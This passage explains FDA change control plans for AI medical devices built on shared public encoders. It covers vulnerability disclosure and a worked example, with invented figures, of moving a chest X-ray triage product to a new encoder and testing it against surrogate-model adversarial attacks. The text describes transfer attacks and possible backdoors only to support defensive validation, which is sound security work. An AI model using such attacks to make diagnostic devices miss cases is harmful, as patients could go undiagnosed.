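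The guidance recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods the manufacturer will use to develop and test each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the manufacturer doesn't need another submission to release a change that follows the plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August 2025 text also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

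In a webinar on the December 2024 edition, FDA gave three types of change that might be suitable:

1. Improving performance by retraining on new data of the same kind from the intended patients.
2. Accepting new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner.
3. Certain changes in use, such as adding evidence for a subgroup within the original patient population.

Retraining the triage product on more X-rays while keeping the same base model fits the first type well. The examples do not include switching to a new base model, but that does not rule it out, because FDA said it did not intend to list every acceptable change and that its review staff decide each case.

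The main obstacle is that a planned change has to be specific and testable. If version 2 of the encoder already exists when the manufacturer writes its plan, the plan can give the file's hash, describe its training data as far as the publisher has disclosed them, and fix the tests and pass marks. FDA might accept that. It is much less likely to accept a plan to adopt "the publisher's next version", because nobody can yet say what that version's architecture, input size or training data will be.

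Even fixed tests would not fully solve this problem, because the manufacturer chose them with the old encoder in mind and the new one could have weaknesses they don't cover, such as a backdoor. FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes and suggests discussing them beforehand through the Q-Submission programme, which a manufacturer changing the base model should certainly do.

If a manufacturer includes a new base, the plan should set pass marks for robustness as well as accuracy. According to National Law Review, the plan's section on methods may need to cover cybersecurity risk management. FDA also lists keeping test data separate, which matters because a test set becomes less useful each time the developer uses it to choose between models.

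In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, FDA says that failing to meet the performance criteria may be a deviation from the plan. Releasing the change anyway would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, so FDA could seize it. Keeping the old version is not a deviation, because manufacturers may choose not to make a planned change.

Security fixes are not automatically exempt from these rules. FDA generally does not expect a new submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device. Closing a network port meets that description, but adversarial fine-tuning or replacing the encoder does not, because either one changes the device's clinical outputs.

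### Vulnerabilities in a shared base

A newly discovered weakness in a public encoder may affect every product built on it, as a flaw in a widely used code library can, but the encoder is harder to fix. A library's publisher can often release a corrected version that otherwise works the same way, but a new encoder produces different features, so every manufacturer has to fine-tune and validate its product again.

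The publisher of a base model may not know whom to warn about a new attack. The MIT licence lets companies use RAD-DINO without telling Microsoft, although MahmoodLab collects contact details from users of UNI2-h. Manufacturers therefore have to watch for new attacks themselves. In the United States, the vulnerability plan that section 524B requires must include coordinated disclosure, in which the people who find a flaw and those who can fix it agree when to publish it. The law also calls for regular patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and faster patches for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

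Hogan Lovells says that FDA's 2025 draft guidance treats cybersecurity as a core part of managing a device on the market, alongside performance monitoring. That monitoring would probably miss a single hidden pneumothorax, so the manufacturer also needs to give outsiders a way to report problems.

#### One weakness, several products

Suppose a researcher publishes a universal pattern that disturbs a chest X-ray encoder, and three companies sell products built on that encoder. One uses a linear probe, one uses LoRA and one has fully fine-tuned the encoder. The pattern may affect each product differently, so each company has to test its own product rather than rely on another's result.

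The first company to find that the pattern works should tell the publisher and the other manufacturers before announcing the finding. If it doesn't know who they are, it can go through CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which coordinates disclosures for medical devices. A public notice that names the encoder helps hospitals find affected products, but attackers can also learn from it which surrogate to use. Withholding the name briefly may be justified while manufacturers add protection, but hospitals can't protect themselves until they know about the risk.

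Replacing an encoder could take months. In the meantime, the manufacturer can recommend controls outside the model, such as image signatures and a maximum wait for unflagged X-rays. It can also add a detector for the published pattern as a stopgap.

A shared base also weakens the protection a hospital gets from using two products. Suppose an attack makes each product miss a pneumothorax half of the time. If their failures are independent, both miss the same case 25% of the time. If they share an encoder, they may fail on the same X-rays, and the rate at which both miss could approach 50%. A hospital that buys a second product as a safeguard should ask both manufacturers which base they use.

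### The triage product moves to a new encoder

Suppose the publisher of the triage product's encoder releases version 2 and reports higher accuracy on several X-ray tasks, and the manufacturer wants to switch. The manufacturer's change control plan names version 2 and limits how much sensitivity the product can lose. The upper end of the 95% interval for the loss must be below 3 percentage points on clean images and below 5 points under attacks from a surrogate built on the product's own base. All figures in this example are invented.

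The manufacturer first records the new file's hash and licence, then checks whether any of its 400 test patients appear in the encoder's training data. The publisher has added another public collection to that data, and 60 of the test patients come from it. These patients were valid for testing version 1, but they can't be used to test version 2 because its encoder was trained on their images.

The developer then fine-tunes version 2. It can't reuse anything it trained for version 1, because the new encoder's features have different meanings. On separate tuning data, the old threshold of 0.5 now flags 17% of patients without a pneumothorax, compared with 10% before. Raising the threshold to 0.58 brings the figure back to 10%. The developer fixes this threshold before looking at the test patients.

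#### Clinical performance

On the original 400 patients, the old product detects 368 cases and the new one 371. The whole gain comes from the 60 patients whose images were in the new encoder's training data. Among those 60, the old product detects 54 cases and the new one 58. Among the other 340, the old product detects 314 and the new one 313.

The manufacturer replaces the 60 patients with others X-rayed after the release of version 2. On the new list of 400, the old product detects 369 cases and the new one detects 368. The new product misses 9 cases that the old one caught and catches 8 that the old one missed. The loss in detection rate is 0.25 percentage points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.3. The whole interval is below the 3-point limit, so the change is acceptable.

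The manufacturer also repeats the calibration, out-of-distribution and natural-corruption tests. It does not need to repeat the usability evaluation, because staff see the same flag on the same screen. It probably does not need to repeat the reader study either, since the product is about as accurate as before, but it should record why the earlier study still applies.

#### Robustness

The adversarial tests use the same budget of 2.55 grey levels. The table shows how many of the 400 cases each product detects.

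| Condition | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 369 | 368 |
| Shuffled noise | 367 | 365 |
| Perturbations from base version 1 | 313 | 341 |
| Perturbations from base version 2 | Not run | 252 |
| Surrogate built on version 1 | 185 | 296 |
| Surrogate built on version 2 | Not run | 121 |
| White-box | 16 | 15 |

The fair comparison tests each product against a surrogate built on its own base, because an attacker who knows about the update would build a surrogate on version 2. In that comparison, the number of detected cases falls from 185 with the old product to 121 with the new one. A tester who reused the previous year's perturbations would instead see the new product detect 296 cases and wrongly conclude that it is much safer.

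In this comparison, the new product misses 96 cases that the old one detected and detects 32 that the old one missed. The loss is 16 points, with an interval from 10.7 to 21.3, which is entirely above the 5-point limit. The white-box results would not have shown this loss, because both products fail almost completely when the attacker has their weights.

A loss like this could easily happen in practice, because a better encoder may change less during fine-tuning and so stay closer to an attacker's surrogate model.

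The manufacturer cannot release the new product under its plan. It could fine-tune version 2 again with adversarial training and repeat the tests, but only if the plan covers that method. It could also make a new submission and argue that signed images reduce the risk enough. It has little reason to hurry with either, because the new product showed no gain in sensitivity on new patients. The manufacturer should keep selling the product based on version 1, as long as its licence for that version remains valid.
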